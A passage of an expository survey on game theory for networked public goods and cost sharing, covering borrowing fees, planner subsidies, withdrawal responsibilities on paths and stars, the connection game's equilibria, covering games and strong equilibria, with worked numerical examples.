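A much simpler rule is to charge every borrower the same fee. *Why You Should Charge Your Friends for Borrowing Your Stuff* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) studies goods such as portable cribs, ski gear and laboratory microscopes, which an owner can lend to anyone within k links. One item is enough for any number of borrowers. Borrowing is free in the basic game, but in a second version each borrower chooses an owner and pays them a fixed access fee.

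Suppose an item costs $100 and each borrower pays the owner a $40 fee. An owner with two borrowers pays a net $20, which is less than the $40 fee for borrowing from someone else. With one borrower, the owner pays $60 and would rather borrow. Two is therefore the follower threshold, the smallest number of borrowers that makes owning at least as attractive as borrowing. The threshold is low when the fee is high.

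Without fees, players with many links are unlikely to buy, because one of their neighbours probably already owns the item. In the two linked stars, one item at each centre would serve everybody, but every equilibrium has at least five owners. More generally, both the price of anarchy and the price of stability can be of order n/k in a network of n players, so even the best equilibrium may be very inefficient.

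With fees, each centre can own an item and collect payments from its four leaves, so neither centre wants to borrow from the other instead. Shin and colleagues prove that the price of stability is then at most of the order of the follower threshold divided by k. If players can borrow only from direct neighbours and the threshold is 1 or 2, at least one equilibrium is optimal.

The price of anarchy can still be of order n, because fees can also lead to equilibria with too many owners. In a group of twelve friends who are all linked to one another, exactly one buys the item in equilibrium when there are no fees. If the item's price is $100 and the borrowing fee is $40, there is also an equilibrium in which four friends each buy one and lend it to two others. Each owner pays $20 after collecting fees, which is less than the $40 fee for borrowing, so no owner wants to switch. The group spends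 $400 on items when $100 would have been enough.

Shin and colleagues also simulated the game on real social networks. Each run started with no owners, and players adjusted their choices until nobody wanted to change. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs in which players could borrow only from direct neighbours. The fee was between a third and half of the item's price, so the follower threshold was 2.

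| Network | Members | Fewest owners needed | Owners without fees | Owners with fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University karate club | 34 | 4 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Hamsterster, a site for hamster owners | 1,858 | 241 | 970 | 426 |
| Advogato, a site for programmers | 5,155 | 806 | 2,643 | 1,196 |

Fees eliminated at least half the purchases in all three networks, but still left about twice as many owners as necessary, or slightly fewer. Lower fees eliminated fewer purchases. With a fee so low that an owner needed 20 borrowers, Advogato had about 2,199 owners. On a chain of 100 players, where nobody has many neighbours, fees of up to half the price made no difference, and a higher fee slightly increased the number of owners, from 43.5 to 45.5.

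A limit on sharing can sometimes replace a fee. Gerke and colleagues give an example in which Isabella and John know each other and each has three other friends who need a lift to a party. If each car has room for three passengers, there is an equilibrium in which Isabella and John both drive and take only those friends. In this model, a driver with room for all their neighbours cannot leave anyone out. With four passenger seats, Isabella and John would therefore have to offer each other a lift, and one of them would stop driving. At least four people then drive in every equilibrium.

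### A payer from outside the network

A planner, such as a government or a foundation, can also pay for effort. If it offers to cover 80% of the cost of the centre's effort on the five-player star, the centre provides 25 units, for which it pays 5 and the planner pays 20. After subtracting the planner's payment, the total net benefit is 25, the highest possible.

No single player would make the same offer, because a player who pays considers only its own benefit, while the planner can weigh the benefits to all five. A leaf that already enjoyed the centre's one unit for free would gain only 8 from the other 24, less than the 20 it would have to pay.

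An outside payer can still choose the wrong recipient. If the planner offers the subsidy to one leaf instead of the centre, that leaf provides 25 units, which benefit only itself and the centre. The other three leaves provide one unit each for themselves. The planner again spends 20, but the total net benefit is about −1.4, lower than with no subsidy.

Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2019), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, study how a planner with a limited budget should change each player's gain from its own effort before the game begins. When one player's effort replaces another's, encouraging one player discourages its neighbours. The best intervention therefore relies most on a pattern in which linked players tend to receive changes in opposite directions. On a star, the centre's gain changes in one direction and the leaves' gains change in the other. With a large enough budget, the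 planner should follow this pattern almost exclusively.

A planner may also pay for links. Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, study players whose effort makes their neighbours' effort more productive, as when firms collaborate on research. Players choose their own effort and how much to invest in each link. If a link would leave neither player worse off even without any effort, the planner should not subsidise it. Subsidising effort achieves the same gain more cheaply, because players who work harder also strengthen their links, whereas a link subsidy must also cover links they would have formed anyway. But if the link itself is a disadvantage to both players, a planner who subsidises both players' effort should also subsidise the link.

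The advice can reverse if players form links without considering how those links will affect later effort. Dasaratha and Shah find that, when the benefits passing between such players are large enough, the planner should subsidise only links. Their planner aims to increase effort, and subsidies matter to it only because its budget is limited. A player who paid its neighbours would instead compare each payment with its own benefit, and would also adjust its own effort.

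Increasing effort does not always increase welfare. *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification* (Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an outsider who can add or remove links, at a cost, so that more players invest. If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a fast method finds the cheapest changes that make everyone invest, but getting at least a given number of players to invest is NP-hard. With a good like the streaming account, the only way to make everyone invest is to remove every link, which leaves each player with an account and nobody to share it with.

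## A shared bill for a connected group

Sometimes the value of a public good depends on how its providers are connected. Suppose eight landowners along a river can each leave part of their land wild. Animals can cross from one plot to the next only if both are wild, so a longer unbroken stretch makes the scheme worth more. All eight landowners benefit, including those who don't take part, whereas the goods in the last section benefited only a provider's neighbours. The scheme also needs a warden, whose salary is the same however many take part and is shared only among the participants.

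Angulo analyses an abstract version of this problem in *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (2026). Each player on a connected network chooses whether to be active. Output is the number of players in the largest component of active players, and every player, active or not, gets a benefit of b from each unit. If anyone is active, the active players must split a fixed bill of C. A cost-sharing rule, announced in advance, specifies each active player's share for every possible set of active players. The rule may treat players differently, but it can't pay anyone to take part.

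### Ceilings on what participants will pay

A player's withdrawal responsibility is the output that would be lost if that player alone became inactive. A participant with a responsibility of 3 loses 3b by leaving but saves their charge, so 3b is the most they would pay to stay. If they leave, the remaining participants still owe the whole bill.

A group therefore can't cover a bill larger than b times the sum of its members' responsibilities. It can cover any bill up to that amount by charging participants in proportion to their responsibilities, which keeps each person's share at or below their ceiling.

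For the group to be an equilibrium, outsiders must also prefer to stay out. If a connected group leaves anyone out, at least one outsider has a link to it and would add one unit of output by joining. That outsider will stay out only if joining costs at least b, and since nobody can owe more than the whole bill, C must be at least b. When C is that large, the rule can keep outsiders away by making any newcomer pay the whole bill.

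Angulo's first theorem combines these conditions. A connected group is an equilibrium under some cost-sharing rule if and only if C is at most b times the group's total responsibility and, if the group excludes anyone, C is also at least b.

### Eight players on a cycle and on a path

From here on, each unit of output is worth 1 to each player. If the eight landowners live around a lake, their plots form a cycle. When one leaves, the other seven are still connected, so everyone's responsibility is 1 and the largest bill they can bear is 8.

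The plots along the river form a path. If the landowner at one end leaves, output falls from 8 to 7. If the fourth landowner leaves, the longest remaining stretch has four plots, so output falls from 8 to 4. The star in the table has one centre and seven leaves.

| Network of eight | Withdrawal responsibilities | Largest bill | Average output after one random withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 1 each | 8 | 7 |
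| Star | 7 for the centre, 1 for each leaf | 14 | 6.25 |
| Path | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 5.5 |

All three networks produce eight units when everyone takes part. But if the warden's salary is 15, the landowners around the lake would have to pay an average of almost 1.90 each, and anyone paying more than 1 would leave. Along the river, charges ranging from 0.75 at the ends to 3 in the middle cover the same salary, and everyone prefers to stay.

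The path loses this advantage under an equal split. The landowners at the ends will pay no more than 1, so eight equal charges can't raise more than 8. Every connected network has at least one player whose responsibility is 1. Angulo shows that any rule under which players with greater responsibility never pay more than others can therefore raise at most b per participant.

### Who must pay

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara form a path with Ben in the middle. Ben's responsibility is 2, because his departure would leave only one connected player, and Ana and Cara each have a responsibility of 1. These are the most each player can pay, so together they can cover a bill of up to 4. Each player must pay at least the part of the bill that the other two can't cover within their ceilings.

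| Bill | Ben's possible charge | Ana's or Cara's possible charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3.50 | 1.50 to 2 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

If the bill is 3, Ana or Cara can pay nothing under a workable rule, but not both, and Ben always has to pay something. As the bill rises, the players with the greatest responsibility are the first who have to pay under every workable rule.

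If Ana and Cara also had a link to each other, Ben's departure would no longer separate them. Everyone's responsibility would then be 1. A bill of 3 would require exactly 1 from each player, and the players could not sustain a bill of 3.50. The extra link would make the group less dependent on Ben, but he would also be willing to pay less.

Longer paths leave more room for choice. On the path of eight, a rule can excuse any one player from a bill of up to 16, because the other seven ceilings add up to at least that much. On the star of eight, the centre must pay something once the bill exceeds 7. Angulo proves that on every connected network of at least three players, a rule can excuse any one player if the bill is at most half the maximum.

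### Why the path can bear the largest bill

Removing a link can't lower anyone's responsibility, since it leaves the other players with fewer routes around a gap. Finding the largest possible total therefore only requires considering trees, which are connected networks without loops.

Every tree has a central player whose departure would leave no branch with more than half of the players. If anyone else leaves, the part containing the central player is still the largest, so the lost output is that of the player who left and everyone beyond them. Across these possible departures, each player's output is lost once for every step between them and the centre. Total responsibility therefore equals the sum of everyone's distances from the centre, plus the central player's own responsibility. On the path of eight, the distances add up to 16 and the central player's responsibility is 4. On the star,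 both figures are 7.

The distances are greatest when each branch is a single line and there are as few branches as possible. Since no branch can hold more than half of the players, there must be at least two, and two lines joined at the centre make a path. Angulo shows that a path of m players can bear a bill of (m + 1)²/4, rounded down to a whole number, and that for five or more players, no other connected network of the same size can bear as much. With four players, a star can bear the same bill as a path.

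Total responsibility also determines how much output the group loses on average when a random participant leaves: the loss is total responsibility divided by the number of participants. The path therefore has both the largest bill and the largest average loss. However, a star can lose more when a particular player leaves. A star of eight produces only one unit without its centre, while a path of eight still produces at least four after any single departure.

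### Why a quarter is the most that players will finance

With 100 players on a path, each gets a benefit of 100 when everyone takes part, so the gross social benefit is 10,000. The largest bill they can bear is 2,550. A bill of 5,000 would still leave the players better off by 5,000 in total, but no cost-sharing rule could sustain full participation.

When a player in the middle leaves, output falls by 50. That player loses 50 and all 100 players together lose 5,000, but the payment ceiling reflects only the player's own loss. Responsibilities rise from 1 at each end of the path to 50 in the middle, so they average about a quarter of the group's size. On average, players will therefore pay about a quarter of what they receive.

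As the group grows, the share of gross social benefit that a path can finance approaches one quarter, and no other network can finance a larger share. Many can finance much less. With 100 players, a star can finance a bill of at most 198 and a cycle only 100, which is 1% of the benefit.

### When the others pick up the bill

These limits would disappear if the scheme collapsed whenever anyone left. Each of the eight landowners, whether around the lake or along the river, would then lose all 8 units by leaving, and their ceilings would add up to 64, the whole gross benefit. Payments are pivotal in this way in Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight game, because nobody makes up for a missing contribution. But in Angulo's game, the remaining players pay the bill and keep whatever output survives.

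*The Possibility of Efficient Provision of a Public Good in Voluntary Participation Games* (Shinohara, 2007) gives another example in which sharing the bill changes who takes part. Three people each value a project at 0.75, and it costs 1. Those who take part go ahead if the project is worth more to them in total than it costs, and they divide the cost in proportion to their benefits. If all three take part, each pays a third. But any of them can leave, knowing that the other two will still go ahead and pay 0.50 each. Full participation is therefore not an equilibrium, although it would be an equilibrium for each person to contribute a third if they chose their own contributions. Once only two take part, neither can leave without ending the project. The equilibria have either two participants or none.

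The project still goes ahead in the better equilibrium, and Palfrey and Rosenthal likewise found that the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium when contributions have a fixed size. The outcome can be worse when a departure reduces output without stopping the project. In another of Shinohara's examples, four people each value one unit of a good at 2 and a second unit at 0.80. Each unit costs 1, and participants share the cost equally. One person takes part and buys one unit. Nobody else joins, because two participants would buy both units and pay 1 each, and the newcomer would gain only 0.80 from the second. The group therefore goes without a second unit that would cost 1 and be worth 3.20 to its members.

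Personalised prices have the same weakness. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, give an example in which two people at Lindahl prices pay 2 and 3 for five units of a good. If the first drops out, the second still buys three units. The first saves 2 and loses only about 1.02 in benefits, and so gains by dropping out. The second would also gain by dropping out if the first stayed. In the classes of preferences that Saijo and Yamato study, full participation becomes harder to sustain as the group grows.

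Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, apply the same concern to bargaining. The Coase theorem states that people reach an efficient outcome if they can enforce voluntary agreements at no cost. In Dixit and Olson's simple public-goods model, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. The results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium.

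All of this assumes that a player who leaves expects the others to stay. Suppose the warden costs 20 and the fourth landowner on the river leaves. The other seven now owe 20 for an output of 4, and no group of seven or fewer can sustain that bill, so more of them would want to leave. Someone who expected the scheme to unravel would pay up to 8 to prevent it, twice the ceiling in Angulo's model. Saijo and Yamato find that, in their own setting, a player takes part only if they expect more than a critical number of others to drop out in response to their own departure. As the group grows, this number rises as a share of the group.

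### Commitment, coordination and the shape of benefits

Angulo's theorem shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that players will reach the equilibrium it supports. With a bill of 20, nobody taking part is also an equilibrium, because a lone participant would pay 20 for one unit. Even if everyone takes part, each landowner on the river is exactly at their ceiling and so indifferent between staying and leaving. Any extra cost of taking part would therefore break up the group.

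Groups that exclude someone also need a credible threat. If the warden costs 16, seven neighbouring landowners on the river can just cover the salary, and a rule can keep the eighth out by making any newcomer pay all 16. But if the eighth joined anyway, everyone would gain from replacing that charge with a small one. All eight would get an extra unit worth 1, and the original seven would also pay less, so an outsider who expects the group to renegotiate has no reason to stay out.

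Players may also know too little about the network to accept their charges. Suppose each player on the path of eight knows the size of the group but can see only three links in each direction, and accepts a charge only if what they can see justifies it. The two middle players can't rule out a hidden route around them, so they will accept charges of only 1 each. The largest bill falls from 20 to 14. With 100 players on a path, it falls from 2,550 to 106.

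The quarter also depends on every unit being worth the same. If the landowners needed an unbroken stretch of only four plots and gained nothing from a longer one, the full river group could lose any one member and still have such a stretch, so nobody would pay. If a stretch shorter than eight were worthless, everyone would be pivotal, even around the lake. Angulo also takes the network as fixed, so players can't add links to make one another easier to replace.

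Limiting the benefits to those who pay would change the ceilings most directly. Guifi.net, a large community network founded in 2004 to bring internet access to rural areas, works this way. In *On the Guifinet Community Network Economics*, Cerdà-Alabern, Baig and Navarro study how its participants, from user associations to commercial internet providers, share the monthly cost of connecting to the rest of the internet. In April 2019, 26 participants each paid a €154 membership fee and divided the rest of the cost according to how much traffic they exchanged.

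A participant that leaves guifi.net has to pay for a connection elsewhere. The four largest participants account for 77% of the traffic, and Cerdà-Alabern and colleagues estimate that if these four left to form their own group, their costs would rise by 54% and those of the remaining participants by 28%. Participants have still repeatedly threatened to leave, sometimes to force a change in the rules. A departure can lower costs for some who stay, because the network buys capacity in large blocks and may then need fewer. If the largest participant left and the others divided the new bill according to what each adds to the cost on average, one would pay about 31% more and another about 4% less.

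## Building a network with freely chosen contributions

Guifi.net's participants divide their bill by an agreed rule, but companies that build links between their networks may have to work out for themselves who pays for which link. Cardinal and Hoefer note in *Non-cooperative Facility Location and Covering Games* that no agency can prescribe how the companies building the internet share the cost of an investment.

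Anshelevich and colleagues model network building as the connection game, in which players offer payments for individual links and anyone may use a link whose cost is covered. Each player has two or more terminals, nodes that the network must connect. Each player wants to spend as little as possible, but will pay any amount rather than leave its terminals unconnected.

When players share the cost of a single action, they can fail to fund it because none of them would pay for it alone. In the connection game, any player would rather buy a whole route than stay unconnected, so building nothing is never an equilibrium. The difficulty comes from the choice between routes, because a route becomes cheaper for one player when another pays for part of it.

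### Properties of every equilibrium

Every pure Nash equilibrium of the connection game has three properties:

- The network contains no loops. A player who was paying for part of a loop could stop, and the rest of the loop would still connect the same nodes.
- Players pay only for links they need. In a network without loops, a single smallest set of links connects a player's terminals, and the player could withdraw any payment outside it.
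- The offers for each link add up to exactly its cost or to zero, for the same reason as in the inoculation game.

### A game with no equilibrium

Four towns lie on a ring, at north, east, south and west. A cable between neighbouring towns costs 1. Ana needs to connect west to east, and Ben needs to connect north to south.

Two cables can serve Ana or Ben but not both, and four would form a loop, so an equilibrium must have exactly three. Suppose the south–west cable is missing. The network then runs from west through north and east to south. Ana uses the first two cables and Ben uses the last two, so Ana must pay for west–north alone and Ben must pay for east–south alone. At least one of them must also contribute to the middle cable, north–east.

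If Ana contributes anything to the middle cable, she pays more than 1 in total. She would do better to stop all her payments and buy the missing cable for 1. That would take her from west to south, and Ben's cable would take her on to east. Ben could likewise save money by buying the missing cable and using Ana's. Neither will therefore pay for the middle cable. The same reasoning applies whichever cable is missing, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

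Ana and Ben would both gain from an enforceable agreement. Each would need two cables alone, at a cost of 2, but three cables would serve them both, at a cost of 1.50 per player. This division is in the core because a player who broke away would have to build a whole route for 2. In the connection game, however, Ana can abandon the plan and still use the cable Ben is paying for.

### A game in which players must split a link

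It might seem simpler to require each link to have a single buyer, but this can remove the only equilibria. Anshelevich and colleagues show this with another game on the ring, with different costs and a direct cable between north and south:

| Cable | Cost | Ana pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| West–north | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| East–south | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| North–south | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| North–east | 5 | 0 | 0 |
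| South–west | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Ana pays a total of 7 to go from west to north, down the direct cable to south, and on to east. Her best alternative is to go around the ring for 8. Ben pays 5, and it would cost him the same to reach south by buying the north–east cable and using Ana's east–south cable. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It remains one if Ana pays anything from 1 to 2 towards the direct cable and Ben pays the rest.

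Neither of them would buy the direct cable alone. Ben would rather pay 5 for north–east, and Ana would rather pay 8 for a route around the ring than 12 for this one. Without the direct cable, they would have to share one of the cables that cost 5. Each already pays 3 for a cable that only they use and could switch to another route for 5, so neither will add more than 2 towards the shared cable, and they would be 1 short. In every other network without loops that serves them both, somebody pays 5 for a cable that they could replace with one costing 3.

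Splitting the cost of the direct cable therefore makes an equilibrium possible. That equilibrium costs 12, while the links west–north, north–east and east–south would connect everyone for 11.

### When everyone needs the same destination

These problems disappear if each player only needs to connect one terminal of its own to a common node, the source. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that this single-source game has an equilibrium in which the players buy the cheapest possible network, so the price of stability is 1.

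Suppose Ana and Ben need a connection to an internet exchange. Ana can connect to a shared hub for 8 and Ben for 3, and a line from the hub to the exchange costs 10. Ana could also buy a direct line to the exchange for 12, and Ben could buy one for 11. The cheapest network connects both of them through the hub and costs 21. If they split the hub line equally, Ana would pay 8 + 5 = 13 in total, so she would buy her direct line instead. The payments therefore have to take account of each player's alternatives.

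The algorithm of Anshelevich and colleagues starts with the links farthest from the source and works inwards. At each link, it takes the players who need that link in turn and has each pay as much as possible, until they have covered the cost. No player's total may exceed the cost of the player's best route that avoids the link. In pricing that route, the algorithm uses what the player would face in the final outcome:

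- Links outside the cheapest network cost their full price.
- Links that the algorithm has already dealt with, on the far side of the current one, cost whatever this player is paying for them.
- The rest of the network is free, because others will pay for it.

In the example, Ana and Ben first pay for their own lines to the hub. The table shows how they then pay for the line from the hub to the exchange.

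| | Paid so far | Best alternative | Most they will add | Share if Ana pays first | Share if Ben pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Ben** | 3 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Both sets of shares give an equilibrium, since no player pays more than their best alternative would cost. The order affects only how much each player pays.

The payments always cover the cost of the cheapest network. Suppose the hub line cost 13, more than the 12 Ana and Ben were willing to add. With those contributions, Ana would pay 12 in total and Ben 11, the same as their direct lines cost. They could both connect directly for a combined 23. The network through the hub would cost 24, so it couldn't have been the cheapest.

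The general proof works the same way, except that an alternative route may begin inside the network. A player might follow existing links to some exit point and then buy a way around the unpaid link. Once the route has left the section beyond the unpaid link, it need not return. The algorithm already ensures that the player pays no more for the existing path through that section than for such a detour.

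We choose the exit points closest to the source, so that every player beyond the unpaid link is at or behind one of them. For each exit point, one player switches to their alternative. That player keeps paying for the links up to the exit point, so anyone behind it stays connected to it and can use the new route from there. All the players now have a connection, and nobody pays more than before. But their earlier payments weren't enough for the original links, so the new network must be cheaper, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the cheapest.

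The test works in only one direction, because a network that the players can pay for is not necessarily the cheapest. If the hub line cost 12, Ana and Ben could barely cover it, and their network would cost 23 in total. But they could connect for 22 if Ben bought his direct line and Ana reached it through the hub.

The theorem also holds when links run only one way, and when players have a limit on what they will pay to connect. A player's limit works like an imaginary direct link to the source at that price. If the cheapest network includes the imaginary link, the player stays unconnected.

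Finding the cheapest network is a hard computational problem. Anshelevich and colleagues avoid it by starting from any reasonably cheap network and asking players for slightly less than each link costs. If the players still fall short, the proof gives a cheaper way to rearrange the network, and the algorithm starts again. It ends quickly with payments that no player could reduce by more than a chosen small percentage.

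Anshelevich (2005), in *Network Design and Management with Strategic Agents*, interprets the price of stability by imagining a network protocol that proposes a solution, which each participant can accept or defect from. Without a proposal, players may end up in a much worse equilibrium. Even a single-source game can have a price of anarchy of N with N players, as the earlier example with two separate paths shows. No connection game can have a higher one, because if an equilibrium cost more than N times the cheapest network, some player would be paying more than that whole network costs and would buy it alone.

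### How a small dispute can affect everyone

When players have different destinations, even the best equilibrium can be nearly N − 2 times as costly as the cheapest network. The example that shows this builds on Ana and Ben's first dispute.

Suppose cables on the ring now cost 0.01 each, and ten more players all need to connect a node X to a node Y. A direct link between X and Y costs 1. A longer route runs from X to north, around half the ring to south, and on to Y. The links at its two ends cost 4.99 each, so the whole route costs 10. The cheapest network uses the direct link and three cables on the ring, and costs 1.03.

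If the ten players use the direct link, they have no reason to pay for the ring, and Ana and Ben can't agree on how to pay for it themselves. So an equilibrium is possible only if the ten players take the long route. Each can pay 1 for it, which is no more than buying the direct link alone would cost. Their route connects north to south for Ben, and Ana needs only one more cable. The total cost is 10.01, almost ten times the minimum, because Ana and Ben can't agree on who pays for cables worth 0.03.

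Anshelevich and colleagues also use such disputes to prove that deciding whether a connection game has an equilibrium is NP-complete. They translate a logic puzzle into a network. For each true-or-false variable, a player chooses between two routes. Each condition in the puzzle becomes a dispute like Ana and Ben's, which settles only if one of the route-choosing players has paid for a link that helps resolve it. The network has an equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

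### Payments that are almost stable

If no equilibrium exists, the players may still be able to pay for the cheapest network in a way that limits how much each could save by deviating. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can cut their payment by more than a factor of α. In a 3-approximate equilibrium, for example, a player who pays 9 may be able to cut that to 3, but no lower.

On the original ring, where every cable costs 1, Ana and Ben can divide the cost of the three cables from west to south in different ways. The calculations here are worked examples.

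| Payments | Ana's bill and best alternative | Ben's bill and best alternative | Approximation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana buys the middle cable | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| They split the middle cable equally | 1.50, 1 | 1.50, 1 | 1.5 |
| They also pay a quarter of each other's cable | 1.50, 1.25 | 1.50, 1.25 | 1.2 |

In the last row, Ana pays 0.75 for west–north, 0.50 for the middle cable and 0.25 for Ben's cable, which she doesn't use. She could save that 0.25. But her alternative route uses Ben's cable, so she would still have to pay the 0.25 if she switched, and that route now costs her 1.25 instead of 1. No way of splitting the cost of these three cables gives a factor below 1.2.

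Anshelevich and colleagues prove that every connection game has a 3-approximate equilibrium in which the players buy the cheapest network. They divide the links each player pays for into at most three groups. If a player paid for only one of these groups and others paid for the rest of the network, the player could not replace that group more cheaply. A player who abandons all their payments must replace every group at once, which costs at least as much as the most expensive group and therefore at least a third of the player's bill.

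A group of links is suitable for a player if, once it is removed from the network, each remaining piece either contains one of that player's terminals or has no player with terminals both inside and outside it. If the player then reconnects their own terminals, everyone else's are connected again too. The replacement links can't cost less than the group they replace, because the original network was the cheapest. The links that only one player uses form one such group, and the proof shows how to divide all the shared links so that nobody pays for more than two further groups.

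A factor of 3 still allows a player to save up to two thirds of their bill by changing what they pay for, so the theorem doesn't show that players would keep paying for the cheapest network. The factor can't always be close to 1, either. Anshelevich and colleagues construct games in which someone could cut their bill by almost a third, however the players split the cost of the cheapest network. For cases where finding that network takes too long, they give a fast method that reaches a factor of about 4.65 on a network at most twice as costly.

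### Depots and other shared facilities

Cardinal and Hoefer study services that must cover a set of requirements, where players freely choose what to contribute. Suppose a road connects each pair of three junctions, and each road needs a repair depot at one of its ends. A depot costs 10 at junction 1 or 2 and 15 at junction 3. Ana is responsible for the road between junctions 1 and 2, and Ben for the two roads that lead to junction 3.

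The cheapest solution is to build depots at junctions 1 and 2 for 20. Ana needs only one of them, so she won't pay for either as long as the other is there. Ben would have to pay the full 20, and he would rather build at junction 3 for 15. But if Ana then pays for a depot at junction 1, Ben needs only the one at junction 2, which costs 10. Once he builds it, Ana stops paying, so no set of depots is an equilibrium.

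If Cara takes over one of Ben's roads, the game has an equilibrium. Ben and Cara each pay 10 for the depot at the far end of their road, which is less than the 15 either would have to pay at junction 3, and Ana pays nothing. Cardinal and Hoefer prove that if each player has only one requirement, covering games like this one always have an equilibrium that achieves the lowest cost.

Players with several requirements can also reach the lowest cost if the roads can be given prices that meet two conditions. The prices of the roads that meet at any junction must add up to no more than a depot there would cost, and the prices of all the roads must add up to the cost of the cheapest set of depots. Each player can then pay the prices of their own roads. At any junction, the other players leave unpaid at least the sum of the player's own prices there, so the player has no cheaper way to cover their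 roads.

In Ana and Ben's case, the largest possible total is 17.50, with prices of 2.50 for Ana's road and 7.50 for each of Ben's. This is less than the 20 they need. If a depot at junction 3 cost 25 instead of 15, the prices could be 10 for each of Ben's roads and zero for Ana's. Ben would then pay for both depots, and nobody would gain by switching.

The prices come from linear programming, a method of minimising costs when players can buy things in fractions. Its duality theorem implies that the largest possible total of the prices equals the lowest cost with fractional depots. In the example, half a depot at every junction would cost 17.50. The prices can therefore cover the cost of whole depots exactly when allowing fractions would not reduce that cost. In that case, a fast method finds both the depots and the payments.

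Without such conditions, covering games have the same problems as the connection game. With k players, the price of anarchy can be k and the price of stability can come close to k − 1. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard even with two players. Games like the one with depots always have a 2-approximate equilibrium on the cheapest solution, and in some games no smaller factor is possible.

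Facility location games add the cost of reaching each facility. If every player has a single client to connect, some equilibrium has the lowest possible cost. The single-source theorem applies in this case because the cost of opening a facility can be treated as the price of a link from that facility to a common source. If players have several clients, the price of stability can again be of order k.

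### Agreements that groups won't break

On the ring with the direct cable, the only equilibria cost 12, but Ana and Ben could connect for 11 if they changed their payments together. If Ana was paying 7 and Ben 5, for example, each would save 0.50 by switching to 6.50 and 4.50. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change its payments together so that every member pays less.

Hoefer (2010), in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, proves that players in a strong equilibrium always buy a cheapest solution. Otherwise, they could all switch to a cheapest solution together and each pay proportionally less. The division of the total cost among the players must also be in the core, because a group that could do better entirely on its own would leave. A game with an empty core therefore has no strong equilibrium.

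The depots show how this can happen even when an ordinary equilibrium exists. Ben and Cara pay 20 in total, but together they could build at junction 3 for 15. No other division would satisfy every pair. Ben and Cara would pay at most 15 together, and Ana and either one of them would pay at most 10 together. Adding the limits for the three pairs gives 35 and counts each player twice, so the three can pay at most 35/2 = 17.50, the same total that the prices reached. For covering and facility location games in which each player has one requirement, Hoefer shows that a strong equilibrium exists exactly when the core is non-empty, and that both depend on fractions offering no saving.

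Having all players connect to the same source doesn't guarantee a strong equilibrium either. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007), in *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*, give an example with three players and one-way links. With slightly adjusted numbers, each pair of players can share a line from the source that costs 19, and another line serves all three for 30. If all three use that line, some pair pays at least 20 of its cost and would switch to its own line. If they use two of the cheaper lines, at a total cost of 38, those who pay would rather buy the line that serves all three.

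The core is empty here, but extending the network can make it non-empty without making the players' agreement any more stable. Suppose everyone also needs one final link to the source, which costs 6. The cheapest network now costs 36, and splitting this into 12 each is in the core, because a pair that broke away would pay 19 + 6 = 25 instead of 24. But in the connection game, some pair still pays at least 20 towards the line that costs 30. That pair can switch to its own line for 19 and keep using the final link, while the third player still pays towards that link. Hoefer uses a larger network with the same structure to show that a non-empty core is not enough for a stable agreement.

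Some networks always have a strong equilibrium. If all players need to connect the same two nodes, they can share the cheapest path. Hoefer shows that in a single-source game where every node belongs to a player, each player can pay for the first link on their own route to the source. Epstein and colleagues prove that a strong equilibrium also exists in single-source games on series-parallel networks, which consist of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side. Their method starts with the players nearest the source. Each player in turn buys the cheapest route available, with free use of everything earlier players bought, so no two players need to split the cost of a link.

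The connection between the core and strong equilibria can fail when players can buy fractions of a resource. Suppose depots at the three junctions cost 3, 5 and 7, and each road has its own player. The cheapest solution is half a depot at each junction, for a total of 7.50, and the core contains a way to divide this cost. But Hoefer shows that nobody will pay for the half depot at the most expensive junction, because both players whose roads end there can buy the same extra coverage for less at the other end of their roads.

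### Turning voluntary payments into a rule

Several of these difficulties arise because a player who changes route can use links that others have paid for. A fixed cost-sharing rule can prevent this. Harks, Hoefer and colleagues (2018) show in *Efficient Black-Box Reductions for Separable Cost Sharing* that such a rule can reproduce any pure equilibrium of a game with free contributions. The rule charges each link's intended users what they pay in that equilibrium. If other players also use the link, one of them pays its full cost.

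Such a rule can also create an equilibrium where free contributions had none. On the original ring, it could charge Ana and Ben 1 each for their own cables and 0.50 each for the middle one. If Ana bought the missing cable and continued along Ben's, she would now have to pay 2 for both. She would rather stay and pay 1.50, and so would Ben.

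## Building a network under a fixed cost-sharing rule

Anshelevich and colleagues also study the connection game with each link's cost split equally among its users. Each player now chooses only a route between their terminals.

On the original ring, this produces the same shares as the rule at the end of the last section. Ana and Ben each pay 1 for their own cable and 0.50 for the one they both use. If Ana went through south instead, she would pay 1 for the missing cable and 0.50 for half of Ben's, so she would save nothing. The same is true of Ben, so this is an equilibrium, and it has the lowest possible cost.

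The equal split also helps in the larger network, where Ana and Ben's dispute forced ten other players onto a more expensive route. The ten can now share the direct link for 0.10 each while Ana and Ben pay 0.015 each. The cheapest network, which costs 1.03, is now an equilibrium.

### The potential function

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a pure equilibrium, using a potential function that Robert Rosenthal had devised for a wider class of games. The potential is a sum to which each link in use contributes its cost times H(x), where x is its number of users and H(x) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x. A link that costs 12 and has three users contributes 12 + 6 + 4 = 22.

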